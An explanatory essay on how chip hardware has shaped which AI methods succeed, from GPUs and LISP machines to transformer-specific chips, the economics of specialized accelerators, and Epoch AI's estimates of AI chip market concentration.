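The fourth step combines two claims. One is delay, in which a good idea succeeds later than it could have. The other is displacement, in which a worse idea wins and the better one never recovers. Historians can look for delay by comparing dates. Displacement is much harder to show, because nobody knows how well the losing idea would have done.

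### Neural networks before and after GPUs

Hooker's main example is the neural network. By her account, backpropagation, the method that calculates how to adjust each weight during training, dates from 1963, and researchers reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Convolutional networks date from 1982, and Yann LeCun and colleagues first trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Most AI researchers did not consider deep networks promising until after 2010.

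Hooker mainly blames the CPU, whose slow path to memory made it impractical to train networks with many layers. Some groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but every new version needed expensive custom silicon, and there was no consumer market to pay for it. GPUs had such a market in video games, so gamers had already paid for the chips' development when researchers began training networks on them in the 2000s.

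Hooker's most striking evidence is a comparison of two systems that learned to recognize cats. Google used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012. A year later, she writes, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. The original papers support a large gap, but not those exact numbers.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a neural network at Google on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos, then looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment at Stanford on servers with GPUs and trained a much larger network.

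| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, smaller network | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| CPU cores | 16,000 | 24 | 128 |
| GPUs | 0 | 12 | 64 |
| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | A couple of days | About 3 days |
| Best neuron's accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |

Hooker's figures seem to describe a single Stanford server, which had four GPUs and two quad-core CPUs. The smallest system that matched Google's scale had three of these servers.

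The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and the Stanford system's at about $20,000. The lower figure probably covers three servers rather than 16, since 16 servers would come to $1,250 each, which would hardly buy a server with four GPUs.

Part of this 50-fold difference came from redesigning the network to suit the GPU. In the original design, each neuron took its input from a small patch of the image, and the Stanford team's first GPU code for this ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of over a trillion. Coates and colleagues then changed the network so that blocks of neurons shared the same patch, which turned each block's work into an ordinary matrix multiplication and raised the speed to as much as 885 billion operations per second.

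The larger network's best neurons were also worse than the smaller network's at recognizing faces, upper bodies and cats. Coates and colleagues concluded that they had not yet found algorithms that could make use of the extra size.

A much smaller network, now known as AlexNet, had more influence. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes training its 60 million weights on two GPUs to sort 1.2 million labeled photos into 1,000 categories. On test photos, the right category was missing from its top five guesses 17.0% of the time. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a version of AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% by the same measure, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

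AlexNet supports the claim of delay, because its basic design and training method were more than 20 years old. But besides the chips, it also used the ImageNet collection of labeled photos, which dates from 2009, and recent training techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training to keep the network from just memorizing its examples. Google's experiment showed that CPUs could also train very large networks for anyone with $1 million to spend. GPUs mattered because they made such training affordable for an ordinary university group, so many more people could try out ideas.

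### Symbolic AI and the LISP machines

Symbolic AI declined even though companies built hardware for it. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers tried to write knowledge down as facts and rules instead of having a network learn it. Hooker argues that this approach stayed popular partly because it fit the field's main programming languages, LISP and Prolog. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers designed to run LISP.

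LISP represents everything, including its own programs, as lists. Each list element is a pair of pointers (memory addresses), one for the item and one for the next element. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of a leading LISP machine company by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, explains why ordinary computers struggled with this. The PDP-10, among the best alternatives in the 1970s, had only 18 bits for each pointer, so a program could reach only 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) memory locations. A short program for calculating factorials took up 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on MIT's experimental LISP machine.

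Symbolics launched its first machine in 1981. Its product revenue reached $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 but fell to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy a few years later. Graylin and colleagues mainly blame management, which never settled on a clear goal and let the research department set the company's direction.

Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, agrees about the management in *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* but puts more weight on the market. He recalls that Sun and Apollo began selling workstations with ever faster and cheaper standard processors, and that new techniques let LISP run well on them, "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Software companies did not want to write products for a special machine that few customers owned. Meanwhile, expert systems, the rule-based programs that had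 driven many of Symbolics' sales, failed to live up to their promoters' claims, and AI fell out of favor around 1988.

This case limits Hooker's argument. Hardware that suits an idea isn't enough to make the idea succeed. Poor hardware also can't explain the decline of symbolic AI, since interest in the field collapsed while LISP was getting cheaper to run on ordinary computers. Rule-based systems survived where they worked, and Weinreb writes that they remain in wide use, often in languages other than LISP.

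LISP machines failed commercially because Symbolics had to fund each new chip from sales in a small market, while Intel and Motorola spread their costs over many more buyers. GPUs avoided this problem because they had a mass market long before AI researchers needed them.

### The transformer and parallel chips

The transformer is a later example of a method chosen partly because it suited the chips. Before 2017, the best translation programs were recurrent networks, which update a running summary after each token. Each update depends on the previous one, so even a GPU with thousands of arithmetic units cannot start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth.

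Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this chain and relied on attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value, and *d*ₖ is the length of each key. Multiplying *Q* by *K* scores how relevant each token is to every other. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and multiplying by *V* mixes information from the whole text according to those shares. Two matrix multiplications therefore handle all the tokens at once.

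An attention layer needs on the order of *n*²*d* operations to process a text of *n* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, while a recurrent layer needs on the order of *nd*². The table uses *d* = 512, as Vaswani and colleagues did in their basic model, and ignores constant factors.

| Text length | Attention, operations | Recurrent, operations | Attention, steps in sequence | Recurrent, steps in sequence |
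|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.3 million | 13 million | 1 | 50 |
| 10,000 tokens | 51 billion | 2.6 billion | 1 | 10,000 |

Attention needs less arithmetic and fewer sequential steps than a recurrent layer to process a short sentence, but about 20 times as much arithmetic to process a long document. On the long document, a processor that did one operation at a time would finish the recurrent layer first. The transformer's advantage on long texts therefore depends on parallel hardware.

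Vaswani and colleagues considered two forms of attention that in theory require similar amounts of computation. They chose dot-product attention because optimized matrix multiplication code made it much faster in practice. It had worked less well than the alternative when keys were long, so they divided the dot products by √*d*ₖ to fix that.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) reported training a basic Transformer model in 12 hours and a larger one in 3.5 days, both on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The larger model scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. The previous best was 26.36, from several models combined. The larger model also scored 41.8 on English-to-French, a record for a single model at the time.

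"Attention Is All You Need" also estimates that GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system, and the larger transformer each took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. GNMT scored 24.6 BLEU on English-to-German translation, and the transformer scored 28.4. Taken at face value, these figures make the transformer the better design whatever the chip.

But these estimates seem to measure GPU time rather than arithmetic. The basic model's 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, divided by 12 hours and eight GPUs, come to 9.5 trillion per second for each GPU, about the P100's top speed. This method counts idle time as work, so it overstates the arithmetic done by models that leave the chip idle, as recurrent networks tend to. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the transformer's merits as a model from its fit with GPUs.

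### How cheap computation orders capabilities

Hardware affects the order in which abilities arrive by making one kind of computation cheap. Suppose that an ability needs a fixed amount of computing and appears once developers can afford it. If the price of computing halves every *T* years, a chip that does the required work *s* times more cheaply brings the ability forward by

$$\Delta t = T\log_2 s$$

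Khan and Mann assumed that CPUs improve twofold every 2.6 years. At that rate, the 50-fold cost gap between the Google and Stanford systems equals about 15 years of CPU improvement. That estimate is probably too high, since part of the gap came from changes to the software and the network. The sevenfold gap in images per joule that Dally and colleagues found between GPUs and CPUs equals about seven years.

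The order changes because *s* differs between abilities. Suppose two abilities would have arrived in the same year on CPUs. If all of the first ability's work runs 50 times more cheaply on an accelerator, it arrives 15 years sooner. If only 80% of the second ability's work runs that much more cheaply, Amdahl's law limits its overall gain to 4.6-fold, and it arrives only six years sooner. The second ability then comes nine years after the first, although it is no harder. The gap shrinks to about three and a half years if developers' spending grows so quickly that the computing they can afford doubles every year.

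### Fast responses in 2026

Dataflow chips, and GPUs running software such as TileRT, now help make fast coding modes and live voice conversation practical. A slower chip can run the same model and give the same answer, so the hardware mostly determines which uses are fast enough to be practical.

A coding agent's steps depend on earlier ones, so adding chips does little to speed up the work. If an agent has to write 30,000 tokens in sequence to fix a bug, it needs ten minutes at 50 tokens per second and about a minute and a half at TileRT's 340. At the faster speed, a programmer can wait for the result and correct it at once.

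People speak only a few words per second, so almost any chip can generate a voice assistant's words fast enough. Chip speed matters more during the pause before the reply, when many models reason in tokens that the listener never hears. A faster chip lets the assistant reason more in the same pause, for example 340 tokens in one second instead of 50. Work that nobody waits for, such as processing documents overnight, gains little from faster chips.

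The makers of dataflow chips are in a similar position to Symbolics in the 1980s, because better software is narrowing their lead over cheaper, more flexible machines. However, no physical limit kept standard processors from running LISP well, whereas memory bandwidth limits how fast a GPU server can answer a single user. The dataflow chips' advantage may therefore last for large models, if enough customers will pay for it.

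### Abilities that suit accelerators poorly

Some methods save arithmetic in ways that accelerators cannot exploit well. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind, in a post on Computer Architecture Today, cite fast feedforward networks, which replace a large matrix multiplication with a tree of decisions. A tree with 1,024 endpoints takes only ten decisions per token. But different tokens take different paths, so the chip can't apply the same weights to many tokens at once.

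Hooker predicted in 2020 that the next few generations of chips would support removing individual weights and storing different weights at different precisions, two ways of shrinking networks that the chips of the time handled badly. Chipmakers have since added partial support. Nvidia's GPUs skip zeros only in a fixed pattern, and they vary the scale of small groups of numbers but not their precision. In both cases engineers kept the part of the idea that fits into regular blocks, much as Coates and colleagues did with their neurons. Hardware seems to change the form of an idea more often than it rules the idea out.

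Whole abilities that accelerators have delayed are harder to name. Hooker points out that people learn from far fewer labeled examples than neural networks do and keep their skills for life, while networks often lose old skills when they train on new data. Learning continuously from each user is a plausible candidate, because accelerators are cheapest when many users share one set of weights, and a model that learned this way would need a separate copy for each user.

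Developers can avoid the problem by saving notes about each user as text, which a shared model can read, or by giving each user a small set of extra weights. But networks forget old skills on any kind of chip, so the ability may be missing mostly because of algorithms. No experiment has yet separated the effect of chips from that of algorithms.

### Merit and the missing comparison

Sutton (2019) offers the main alternative to Hooker's reading. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computing have beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in their own understanding, which helped for a while but then lost to search or learning on a larger scale. On this view, neural networks won on merit, because what matters in a method is its ability to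 improve with more computing.

Sutton's argument explains symbolic AI better than Hooker's does. Cheaper computing did little for expert systems because people still had to write the rules. His argument is less convincing about why one method wins when all of them improve with more computing, because chips do not lower the price of every kind of computing equally. Sutton notes that the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware for search. Searching a tree of possible moves is a very different job from multiplying large matrices. A method can grow only with the kind of computing that somebody sells. Sutton's examples are also all methods that succeeded, so they cannot include one that would have done well on a machine nobody built.

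Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg argue that better algorithms can be worth as much as decades of better chips. They are responding to the view that when everybody uses the same kind of chip, improvements add up and ideas compete on equal terms. They compare a 30,000-fold hardware speedup between the 1980s and 2020 with a similar gain from a single algorithm, the kD tree, which quickly finds the stored items most similar to a given one. A field that tries only algorithms that suit matrix hardware could miss a gain like that.

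Hooker grants that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She still finds the evidence compelling, largely because of capsule networks, whose merits are in dispute. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) makes the stronger claim that GPUs made the transformer the easy choice rather than the right one. Much of the support for this is that different brain regions have different structures. That is a reason to try other designs, but it doesn't show that any of them, given the same effort, would beat a transformer.

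Historical cases also have a selection problem. The delay to neural networks is visible only because they eventually succeeded. A good idea that hardware suppressed permanently would look just like a bad one. History can therefore show that a good idea was delayed until cheap parallel chips arrived and that a weaker one failed despite well-suited machines, but not how many good ideas hardware has permanently suppressed.

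Experiments could help explain why neural networks took so long to succeed. Researchers could train LeCun's 1989 network on modern chips and data, then train a modern design with only the computing power available in 1989. Varying chips, data and algorithms separately would show how much each contributed to the delay. This method would not work for ideas that nobody developed far enough to test.

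### More general accelerators

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg propose making matrix chips more programmable rather than abandoning them. Their precedent is the GPU, which began as a graphics chip. They also cite YouTube's video chip, whose designers used fixed circuits only for computationally heavy steps that rarely change. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) suggests combining fixed units for the most important operations with a flexible part for new ones, even if this makes the chip less efficient. Yazdanbakhsh also wants to cut the time a new chip takes from two or three years to months.

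The essay warns that chips built for transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. That worry looks weaker now that Amazon supports diffusion models on its chips.

Dally estimates that instructions use little of a current GPU's energy, so programmability itself seems to take fairly little energy. More flexible chips would help ideas held back by missing kernels or unsupported operations. They would do less for designs that need scattered pieces of data, because those designs are limited mainly by fetching that data from memory.

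Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg concede that their proposal faces a chicken-and-egg problem, much like the one for capsule chips. Nvidia introduced CUDA six years before AlexNet and could rely on gamers to buy its GPUs in the meantime. A company that adds general features to an AI chip today needs customers who will pay for them before anyone knows which new idea will use them.

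## Economic models of when specialized chips pay off

Gamers paid for the early development of GPUs, but the designer of an AI-only chip has to recover development costs from AI customers. Whether the designer can depends on how many chips they buy and how long the chip stays better than the alternatives. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018; revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, 2021) models this trade-off.

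### The buyer's choice

In the model, a buyer chooses between one specialized chip and, for the same money, a series of general-purpose chips bought over several years. The specialized chip is much faster at first but never improves, while each new general-purpose chip is faster than the last. The better choice is whichever does more work over the whole period.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
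| *S* | Initial speed of the specialized chip, relative to a general-purpose one | 2, 10 or 100 |
| *N* | Number of specialized chips produced | To be found |
| *F* | Fixed cost of the specialized design | $30 million |
| *κ* | Cost of making one more chip of either kind | $50 |
| *m* | Years a buyer keeps a general-purpose chip | 4 |
| *λ* | Yearly improvement of general-purpose chips | 48% or 8% |

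About half of Intel's costs were fixed, so the model puts the cost of a general-purpose chip at 2*κ*, or $100. A specialized chip costs *κ* + *F*/*N*, because its buyers share the design cost. If sellers add the same percentage markup to both, the price of one specialized chip keeps a buyer supplied with general-purpose chips for *T* years, where

$$T=\frac{m}{2}\left(1+\frac{F}{\kappa N}\right)$$

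The specialized chip pays off if its speed-up is at least the average speed of the general-purpose chips over those years, relative to the first one:

$$S\ \ge\ \frac{(1+\lambda)^{T}-1}{T\,\ln(1+\lambda)}$$

Suppose a company makes 167,000 specialized chips. Each costs $230, including $180 of the design cost. The same money buys 2.3 general-purpose chips, which would last the buyer 9.2 years if used one after another. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, they will be 37 times faster after 9.2 years and about 10 times as fast on average over that period. The specialized chip therefore has to be about 10 times faster than today's general-purpose chip to break even.

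The table gives the break-even volumes. General-purpose chips improved by 48% a year in 2000–2004 and by 8% a year in 2008–2013, according to US price statistics. The years of use follow from the formula for *T*.

| Speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | Years of use | Chips needed at 8% a year | Years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10× | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
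| 2× | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

In the early 2000s, a market of about 83,000 chips justified a specialized design only if it was 100 times faster than a general-purpose chip, but a decade later a design twice as fast was enough. Thompson and Spanuth conclude that slower improvement in general-purpose chips made specialization worthwhile for many more applications.

The assumed years of use are a serious weakness, since nobody runs a chip for 82 years. A more realistic version would have both kinds of chip last four years and let the buyer run several general-purpose chips in parallel, as neural networks allow. The break-even volume is then *F* / (*κ*(2*S* − 1)), which gives about 3,000 chips for a 100-fold speed-up, 32,000 for a tenfold one and 200,000 for a twofold one. The rate of progress no longer appears in the formula and matters only because it affects how long a design stays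 competitive. The slowdown may therefore explain less of the move to specialized chips than the original model implies, though large speed-ups and large markets still favor specialized chips.

### A fast lane and a slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth compare computer chips to electric motors. In the 1910s, Hamilton Beach sold one motor for $11.50 that could power several household appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Motors did not get better and cheaper quickly enough for one design to serve every purpose, so appliances ended up with their own motors. CPUs did improve that quickly for decades, because each new use brought in money to develop the next chip.

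The paper forecasts that this cycle will run in reverse. As CPUs improve more slowly, some users move to specialized chips. CPU makers then have fewer sales to pay for the next generation, so progress slows further and more users leave. Deep learning ends up with faster specialized chips, while applications that gain little from special hardware, have too few users or cannot coordinate their demand are left with slowly improving CPUs.

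Databases are an example of the first problem. If two people each withdraw $100 from an account holding $125, the bank must process the requests in order, so processing many at once is risky. Climate modeling could use specialized chips, but the field is small and mostly uses standard ones.

Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. At the paper's estimate of $11 per line, adapting a 100,000-line program costs about $1 million, and adapting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. Because the break-even volume rises in proportion to the fixed cost, adding $500 million to the $30 million design cost would raise the break-even volume for a chip with a tenfold speed-up from 27,000 to about 480,000, even with slow CPU progress.

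The forecast was right about deep learning, but AI computing has fragmented less than it suggested. GPUs became a shared platform, and AI sales fund each new generation. Their energy efficiency improves by roughly 30% to 40% a year, which is closer to the rate for CPUs in 2000 than in 2010. A company designing an even more specialized AI chip now competes with GPUs, so the table's fast-progress column is the better guide to its prospects.

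### What a design costs now

Hooker's figure of $30–80 million for a new chip matches Thompson and Spanuth's estimates of $30 million on an older manufacturing process and about $80 million on the most advanced one in 2018. Companies seldom publish current design costs, but startups' spending gives a rough range.

At the low end, Taalas, a Toronto startup, spent $30 million and employed 24 people to produce its first chip, according to its chief executive, Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The chip used TSMC's 6-nanometer process, which was no longer the most advanced. At the high end, Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) reports more than 400 engineers and $800 million raised for a chip on TSMC's more advanced N4P process. That money also covers racks, software and a factory, so it overstates the cost of the chip alone. Dally's figure of 3,000 person-years for a new Nvidia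 GPU implies a cost of about $900 million, assuming $300,000 per person-year.

For example, if a specialized chip costs $200 million to design and each unit saves its owner $5,000 compared with buying a GPU, the design breaks even at 40,000 chips ($200 million ÷ $5,000). At the same saving, a $30 million design breaks even at 6,000 chips and an $800 million design at 160,000.

The answer also depends on how long the chip stays useful. Suppose the $5,000 accumulates over four years, either evenly at $1,250 a year or in yearly amounts that shrink from $2,000 in the first year to $500 in the last as better GPUs arrive.

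| Illustrative case | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of use | $5,000 | 40,000 |
| Two years of use, even savings | $2,500 | 80,000 |
| Two years of use, shrinking savings | $3,500 | 57,000 |
| Chip arrives a year late, shrinking savings | $3,000 | 67,000 |

If a chip's savings are spread evenly over its useful life, halving that life doubles the break-even volume. If the savings shrink over time, a one-year delay reduces the total more than halving the life does, because the lost year is the one in which the chip's advantage is largest.

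### Etched and the transformer-only chip

Etched, a startup in San Jose, bet in 2022 that transformers would take over AI. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers. Etched claimed that Sohu ran Llama 70B at more than 500,000 tokens per second and was ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's B200. The tradeoff was that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks, or the recommendation models behind Instagram's ads.

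Etched has since moved to chips that support a variety of model designs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (2026). A company announcement carried in AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip* lists Mamba, a state-space model, among the designs its systems now run. A chip for transformers alone would have lost its market if developers had switched to another model design. Thompson and Spanuth warn that a chip design becomes obsolete quickly if the calculations keep changing.

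Etched announced in *From Zero to One* (August 2026) that it had shipped its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street tested the chip, said it was pleased with the early results and led a $700 million investment in the company. Before that delivery, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* noted that Etched had released no third-party benchmarks. Jane Street's assessment is not a substitute for them, because the firm is also an investor.

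GPUs improved during the four years between the bet and the first delivery. Ibarra and colleagues measured five times the performance per dollar on Nvidia's Vera Rubin as on its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. If that gain applied to Etched's workloads, a tenfold advantage over the B200 would be only about twofold over Vera Rubin. In the model's fast-progress case, that drop raises the break-even volume from 167,000 chips to a million. The exact volumes don't apply to AI accelerators, which cost far more than $50 to make, but the sixfold increase does.

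### Taalas and the one-model chip

Taalas goes further and builds a single model's weights into the chip's circuits. Its first chip, the HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, at about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Bajic claims the chip is nearly ten times faster than the best alternative, uses a tenth of the power, and costs a twentieth as much to build. The company also claims 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

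The speed is plausible because the chip never has to move the weights. Most weights are 3-bit numbers, so reading all 8 billion of them 17,000 times a second would take at least 51 terabytes per second, over six times the B200's memory bandwidth. But these speeds are for a single user, so a 73-fold lead does not mean that tokens are 73 times cheaper. Bajic concedes that the short number formats reduce the model's quality, and Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit numbers in its next generation.

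The HC1 chip that Taalas unveiled in February 2026 has Llama 3.1 built in, a model Meta had released 19 months earlier, in July 2024. Owners can adjust the length of text the model handles and add small sets of extra weights, but any larger change requires a new chip. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) points out that new models replace the leading ones every few months, so such a chip starts to become outdated as soon as it works.

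Taalas's answer is to make new chips quickly and cheaply. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and Bajic says a new model can be turned into hardware in two months. SiliconANGLE describes the two months as the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. If so, manufacturing and testing would take additional time.

Reusing the other layers spreads the design cost over several models. Suppose the shared design costs $30 million, each model's own layers cost $2 million, and each chip saves $5,000. With one model, the break-even volume is 6,400 chips. With ten models, each model's share of the cost is $5 million, and it breaks even at 1,000 chips. A short model life then matters much less, if customers keep ordering new versions.

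Model size is a harder problem. SiliconANGLE reports that Taalas's second chip, the HC2, targets models of about 20 billion weights. At that capacity, GLM-5's 744 billion weights would fill about 37 chips. GLM-5 uses few of its weights for any one token, and the idle weights would take up expensive silicon. The chips are therefore better suited to small models that stay in use for a long time, such as those that sort documents or run voice assistants, than to the most capable models.

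Thompson and Spanuth's model counts only the total work a chip does, so it leaves out the extra that buyers may pay for very fast answers and the value of uses that slower chips cannot serve. For such uses, the break-even volume could be much lower than the model predicts.

In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, whose technology it plans to combine with its own Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2026). The GPUs could run new and large models while hard-wired chips handle stable ones. The companies did not disclose the price and expected to close the deal in the fourth quarter, subject to regulatory approval.

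### One designer or several

A fixed design cost favors whoever can spread it over the most chips. An $800 million design adds $800 to the cost of each chip if a company makes a million of them, and $40,000 if it makes 20,000. Small buyers therefore have to buy from somebody else, while large buyers can design their own chips or buy them, depending on how much the seller charges.

Thompson and Spanuth's assumption of equal markups is a weakness here. A dominant seller can charge far more than its costs, and avoiding that margin is one of the main reasons for a company to design its own chip. Suppose that three companies need 1 million, 500,000 and 200,000 chips, that fifty others need 20,000 each, and that a new design costs $800 million.

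| Saving per chip from an own design | Break-even volume | Companies that design their own |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 160,000 | 3 |
| $2,000 | 400,000 | 2 |
| $700 | 1,140,000 | 0 |

The same design cost leads to one designer or to four, depending on the dominant seller's price. That seller could keep the whole market by charging less, but it would give up much of its profit. High fixed costs therefore imply that there will be few designers, but not exactly how many. They also imply that large buyers can negotiate better prices than small ones, since only large buyers can credibly threaten to leave.

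Startups are a third possibility, because they can pool the demand of many customers. So far the large designers have been quick to buy them, fund them or license their technology. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in a deal reported at $20 billion and backed a $300 million investment in Etched, while AMD is buying Taalas. Bajic said that joining AMD would bring "scale, engineering resources and global reach", which are the advantages large firms have in the theory. Cloud companies also pool demand by renting out chips that small users could never afford to design, which widens access to the chips but leaves a few owners in control of them.

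Design costs could also fall. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AI agents are sharply reducing the cost of starting a chip design. If an $800 million design instead cost $100 million, the break-even volume at a saving of $5,000 per chip would drop from 160,000 chips to 20,000, and each of the fifty smaller buyers in the example could barely afford its own design.

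Cheaper chip designs would not lower the cost of factories, which have much larger fixed costs. A leading-edge plant cost about $7 billion in 2017, and that cost had risen by 11% a year for 25 years while the chip market grew by about 5% a year. The number of companies with such plants fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if these trends continued, the market could support only one manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032, though they offered this as proof that the trends could not continue. The market for AI accelerators is already close to having one manufacturer, since TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. The likely result is a handful of designers that depend on a single manufacturer.

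The most specialized chips reduce that dependence a little. Taalas's design needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, both of which have been scarce. But TSMC still makes the chip, and Taalas can only build a model into it that somebody has already trained, usually on GPUs or TPUs. Taalas also needs the model's weights. Bajic chose Llama partly because its weights are public. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret would have to trust the chip designer with them or design the chip itself.

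## Shipment and ownership data on who controls AI computing

The economics of chip design favor a few designers that depend on one dominant manufacturer. Sales figures can help show whether the market is that concentrated, but most chip companies don't publish them. The fullest public record is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that reconstructs sales from financial reports, analysts' estimates and company announcements. Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips and who uses them, since the owner and the user are often different companies.

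### How Epoch AI counts chips

To estimate Nvidia's chip sales, Epoch AI starts with the AI computing revenue that the company reports every quarter. It divides that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, two chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which works out to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Epoch AI estimates 4.3 million. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the figure at 4 million chips for $100 billion, excluding China. For the newer Blackwell generation, Epoch AI estimates 2.54 million chips, about 15% below the 3 million that Huang disclosed.

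Google does not publish its TPU numbers, so Epoch AI works from the accounts of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, and roughly $12 billion of that seems to have come from Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and converts the cost to a price using Broadcom's profit margin:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{manufacturing cost}}{1-\text{margin}}$$

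A chip that costs $5,000 to make and sells at a 60% margin has a price of $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google's Ironwood is $12,000.

The number of chips then depends on which generation Google was buying. To compare generations, Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100s. The table shows what $12 billion would buy if Google spent it all on one generation.

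| TPU | Median price to Google | Chips for $12 billion | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e (2023) | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e, or Trillium (2024) | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7, or Ironwood (2025) | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

The same spending can therefore buy three times as much computing capacity. In January 2026, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than Epoch had assumed. This revision raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36% but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

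Epoch AI's largest miss was its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2. In January 2026 it estimated about 2.5 million chips, mainly from the size of the data centers Amazon was building for Anthropic, and it noted in the data that it was relatively confident the total exceeded 2 million. In February Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted Amazon's figure, which removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 3–4%, from its world total.

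Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses the higher figure and suspects that the lower one covers only chips made entirely within China.

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The database also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and startups such as Cerebras, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they made up 10%, a company with 66% of the tracked capacity would have about 59% of the total.

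### What the designers have shipped

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips but over 66% of the computing capacity, because its chips are more powerful on average. Google was second. Huawei made about 6% of the chips shipped in 2025.

Those totals include the years when Nvidia had almost no competition, so it is hard to tell from them whether its lead is shrinking. Quarterly sales are more useful. The table breaks down the capacity shipped in two quarters a year apart. It uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates, except that the Trainium2 figures are 44% lower, in line with Amazon's later disclosure.

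| Designer | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 63% | 64% |
| Google | 14% | 21% |
| AMD | 13% | 5% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% |
| Huawei | 3% | 4% |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 1.3 million | 3.7 million |

Google's gain came mostly at AMD's expense. In April 2025, US export controls blocked the chip AMD had designed for China, and demand for its MI325X chip was unexpectedly weak.

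The Herfindahl index turns such a list into one number by adding up the squares of the shares. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. For the third quarter of 2025 it is

$$64^2+21^2+5^2+6^2+4^2=4{,}096+441+25+36+16=4{,}614$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration in AI chip design, measured by computing capacity, was 4,614, compared with about 4,400 a year earlier. The difference is too small to mean much given the errors in the estimates. Both values are above 1,800, the level above which the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. The growth of Google's TPU did not reduce the concentration. Counting chips instead of capacity lowers the index, but with Nvidia at 50% it would still be at least 3,125, the value if the other four designers had equal shares.

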